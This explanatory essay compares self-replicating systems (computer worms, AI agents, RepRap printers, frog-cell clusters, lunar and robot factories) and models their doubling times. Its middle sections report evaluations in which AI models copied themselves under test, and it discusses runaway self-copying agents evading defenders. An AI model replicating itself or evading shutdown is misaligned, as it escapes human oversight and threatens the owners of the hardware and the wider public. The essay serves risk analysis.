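The usual estimate, partly guesswork, is that the worm reached about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Programmers at several universities analysed the worm and circulated repairs within days. The worm could not change in response, so each repair worked against every copy.

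Later worms left no time for this. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that the number of computers infected by the Slammer worm in January 2003 doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. The worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in all. Its growth slowed after about three minutes because its own traffic was filling the network. The maker of the vulnerable software had released a patch six months earlier, so most of the people who escaped had prepared beforehand.

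### AI systems that could copy themselves

A worm follows fixed instructions, while an AI agent, which carries out tasks by itself, might find its own way round an obstacle. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that AI systems' success rate on some of the tasks involved in self-replication rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI warned that it ran the tests in controlled, simplified settings, and that success in them does not mean a system could copy itself and survive in real conditions.

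*RepliBench*, an earlier set of AISI tests (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025), divided self-replication into 20 groups of tasks. When allowed ten attempts at each task, the best system tested succeeded more than half the time in 15 groups, and in nine groups when given only the hardest versions. The systems struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running for long periods.

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) reported that one openly available model copied itself completely in 50% of trials and another in 90%. The title overstates the result, because the researchers told the models to replicate and gave them the access they needed. The trials therefore left out much of the opposition a runaway system would meet.

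High scores on separate tasks can still add up to a low chance of multiplying. Suppose that replication takes five steps and that a system completes each one 60% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes all five in

0.6⁵ ≈ 8%

of attempts. A population grows only if each copy produces more than one other on average before someone shuts it down, so each would need about 13 attempts. With 90% success at every step, the whole process would work 59% of the time, and two attempts would be enough. A modest improvement on each step could therefore take a system from almost certain extinction to exponential growth. AISI's figures also date from 2025, and newer systems are more capable, so its warning about real conditions may need regular checking.

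Hardware sets another limit. The 2003 worm took up only a few hundred bytes and could run on an ordinary server, but a leading AI model needs several expensive chips. If there were ten million suitable chips and each copy needed eight, the number of copies could double only about 20 times before they occupied every chip. The chips' owners would probably notice long before that. A smaller model could run on many more machines, but it would be less able to overcome attempts to stop it.

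### How much of itself a machine can make

Physical replicators are much less advanced. The best-known attempt, RepRap, is a 3D printer that prints many of the plastic parts for another 3D printer. An early version could make about half of its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts, but it could not make its motors or electronics. Rhys Jones, Patrick Haufe and colleagues estimated in *RepRap* (2011) that about 4,500 machines had appeared in two and a half years. Starting from one machine, that is a doubling about every two and a half months, but enthusiasts had to buy the missing parts and assemble the machines.

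Living material has come closer to von Neumann's container of floating parts. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman and colleagues (2021) put small clusters of frog cells in a dish of loose cells. The clusters swept the loose cells into piles, and some piles grew into clusters that did the same. Copying required the researchers to supply every cell, and it usually stopped after one or two generations. A computer-selected shape extended this to four at most.

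Factories already use robots to assemble robots, but they depend on suppliers for bearings, magnets and chips. No existing system makes all of its own parts from raw materials, and chips would probably be the hardest to make because they require extremely pure materials and enormous specialised plants.

Alex Ellery, the engineer who suggested looking for traces of alien mining on the Moon, also wants people to build replicators there. He proposes avoiding chips. Most machines consist of motors and something to control them, so he has worked on printing electric motors and on building control circuits from vacuum tubes, which need far fewer materials than chips. These circuits would be large and slow by modern standards, which might be acceptable in a lunar mine but would make them poorly suited to controlling a strategic replicator.

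Other plans accept imports at first. NASA's 1980 study, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, sketched a 100-ton lunar factory that would copy itself in a year, with a few per cent of its parts still coming from Earth. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2013) starts with simple equipment, and each generation makes a larger share of the next. In its model, 12 tonnes of cargo from Earth become 156 tonnes of industry in about 20 years, and 41 tonnes can become 40,000. If both take 20 years, the first doubles about every five years and the second every two. These figures are calculated, and nobody has tested the equipment on the Moon.

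### How fast an automated industry could double

Human workers can't double in a year, so an industry that needs them can't keep doubling that fast either. If robots did all the work, growth would depend mainly on how long it took the equipment to produce its own replacement value. Suppose that an industry reinvests a share s of its output, that its equipment is worth k years of output, and that a fraction δ wears out each year. It grows at a rate

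g = s/k − δ

and doubles in ln 2 / g years. With a quarter of output reinvested, k at 3 and δ at 5%, the doubling time is about 21 years, which is close to that of today's world economy. If the industry reinvested everything, it would double in about two and a half years. If machines that never slept also tripled the output of the same equipment, k would fall to 1 and the doubling time to about nine months.

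Construction delays matter a great deal when growth is this fast. If every new plant took three years to build, the nine-month doubling time would become about two years, because much of the investment would be tied up in unfinished plants. Even if a robot can assemble another robot in a day, we can infer little from that about how fast industry could double, because mines, power stations and chip plants take much longer to build than robots do.

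Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, estimate that factories run by AI and staffed by robots could reproduce themselves about once a year with current physical technology. They think tiny machines might eventually do so in days or weeks, but call this very uncertain. A year is plausible under the formula if builders can shorten the delays. The estimate assumes that AI can do all the mental work and robots can do every physical job. It leaves open whether landowners, voters and regulators would allow so much construction.

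### Which cases a capable opponent can handle

The table divides software into worms and AI agents, because they would be very different opponents.

| | What it consumes | Doubling time | Main limit | Needs intelligence? | Who opposes it | Exists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror bacteria | Nutrients, possibly living hosts | Unknown; some ordinary bacteria take 20 minutes | Usable food | No | Scientists and funders now, doctors after a release | No |
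| Computer worm | Processor time and network capacity | 8.5 seconds for the 2003 worm | Vulnerable computers | No | System administrators | Yes |
| Self-copying AI agent | AI chips and money | Unknown | Hardware and security | Yes | AI companies, chip owners, other AI systems | Only in controlled tests |
| Robot factories | Ore, energy and land | About a year, by estimate | Parts they can't make, construction time | Yes | Regulators and rival states | Only in part |
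| Grey goo | Living matter | 100 seconds until heat slows it | Heat and scarce elements | No | Defensive machines, if built in time | No |
| Von Neumann probe | Asteroids and planets | 500,000 years between stars, by Matloff's estimate | Travel time | Some | Whoever already holds the star | No |

The argument that more capable agents would defeat replicators is strongest for computer worms. Programmers can find a flaw that every copy shares and send the fix over the network the worm used. They can beat the fastest worms only if they prepare beforehand, but most of the network survives and can be repaired.

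People are far more intelligent than bacteria but might still fail to stop mirror bacteria. They already know the general form of a drug that should work, but they have no way to deliver it to every field and river before the bacteria evolve resistance. Grey goo would present the same difficulty unless defensive machines were already everywhere. In both cases, intelligence helps most before the first release, because a few laboratories are much easier to monitor than a biosphere.

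A self-copying AI agent could respond to its opponents, so the advantage programmers had over the Morris worm would shrink or disappear. The defenders would have to rely on their much larger share of the chips, which could run equally capable systems of their own. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption suggests that they should keep most of the advantage this share gives them, if they find the runaway copies early and their own systems do what they intend. The same holds for probes, except that a civilisation would have thousands of years to prepare and would need to be at the star where the probes are.

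Whoever controls robot factories may be the most capable agent in the contest, which reverses the usual roles. If the factories' output doubled every year while a rival's economy grew by 3% a year, they would overtake it in about seven years, even if they started at a hundredth of its size. Even a rival with better science, wiser laws and a wider range of aims would then have to build its own robot factories to keep up.
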